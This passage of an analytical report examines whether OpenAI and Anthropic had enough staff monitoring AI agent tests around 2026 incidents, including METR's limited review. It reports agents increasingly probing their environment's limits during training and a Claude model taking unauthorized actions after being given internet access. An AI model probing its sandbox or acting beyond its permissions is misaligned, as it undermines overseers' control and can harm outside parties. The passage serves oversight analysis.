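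The lack of a finding about staffing is only weak evidence that OpenAI had enough people, because the technical report concentrates on technical lessons and the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings. Neither account discusses workloads, though an overworked employee is more likely to let a test continue. After the attack, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment but didn't say how many. It now also expects responders to be available day and night, and to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Both steps suggest that it needed more people on this work than before.

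Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's training may also have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. When OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run, it found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment. A larger alignment team might have found this sooner, but the existing team might have too if it had been monitoring for it.

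The reported break-up of Preparedness came at the end of July, after the attack, so it can't have been a cause. OpenAI was reorganizing its other safety teams the week of the attack, but does not give that as a cause.

METR could not settle the staffing question because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation process and planned changes. Its own work shows the value and limits of a small team with AI tools. Three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, or more than 70 for each person's day on site. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

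Anthropic's clearest shortage of human attention came in the spring, before its July disclosures, when reviewers could not keep up with new training environments. It blamed the open internet connection in the incidents it disclosed on an outside organization's faulty setup. That does not explain a separate case that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. Fixing that kind of behaviour requires alignment researchers as well as the people who set up tests.

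Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. If the terms resemble those of OpenAI's review, METR will again be able to say little about whether the company had enough people monitoring its tests.
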